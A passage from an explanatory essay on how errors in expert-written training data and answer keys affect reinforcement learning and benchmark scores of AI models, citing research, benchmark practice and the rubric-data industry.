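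*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that training on wrong answers is less safe than it can appear. The researchers rechecked the "wrong" answers in their training data, because any correct ones among them could make such training look safer than it is. They also point out that errors in real data are often systematic and ambiguous instead of random.

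That last point limits what the inequality can show, because the inequality describes averages across many questions. On a question with a wrong key, a right answer never earns the reward, however favourable the average is elsewhere. Choosing questions that models fail also makes the average worse. If 72% of the questions have wrong keys, right answers earn the reward on only the other 28%. Much of this research concerns mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a physician's rubric.

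The mathematicians in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out a full solution to each question they submitted, which in several cases exposed a mistake. Many also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing how five AI models had replied. The mathematicians later went back and reviewed again any of their questions that no model had solved. A developer could also have a second expert solve each of those questions without seeing the answer key, since an author who believes an outdated rule will probably confirm it. The developer would have to pay the second expert for the time, and pay the author even if the question was dropped.

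### What laboratories disclose

Training data may contain more mistakes than public tests, because contractors often work under time pressure and outside auditors never see the results. But it may contain fewer, because a developer can have several people review each question and discard any batch that makes the model worse. Laboratories seldom publish the figures needed to tell which is true. OpenAI has reported how often experts agreed when grading two of its tests, GDPval and HealthBench, but those figures don't cover training data or measure how often the experts were right.

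Developers can reasonably answer that the method works. Dzieza reports that earlier models, trained on chatbot replies graded by large numbers of people, sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Developers therefore paid professionals to write exacting criteria. Foody, who profits from this demand, argues in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that laboratories need rubrics more than raw text. The controlled tests described earlier partly support him, since training on rubrics improved small models' answers to medical questions. Developers also study each batch's effect before ordering another, and they keep buying. Mercor's gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, four months after passing $1 billion, according to Dagens PS.

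Experts find the models harder to stump. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from experts' data, because developers also train larger models and use more problems that a computer can check. A batch of expert data can also improve a model overall while teaching it particular mistakes. If the developer measures progress with a test written by people who believe the same outdated rule about infant fever as the experts, the model's score will rise when it learns the rule.
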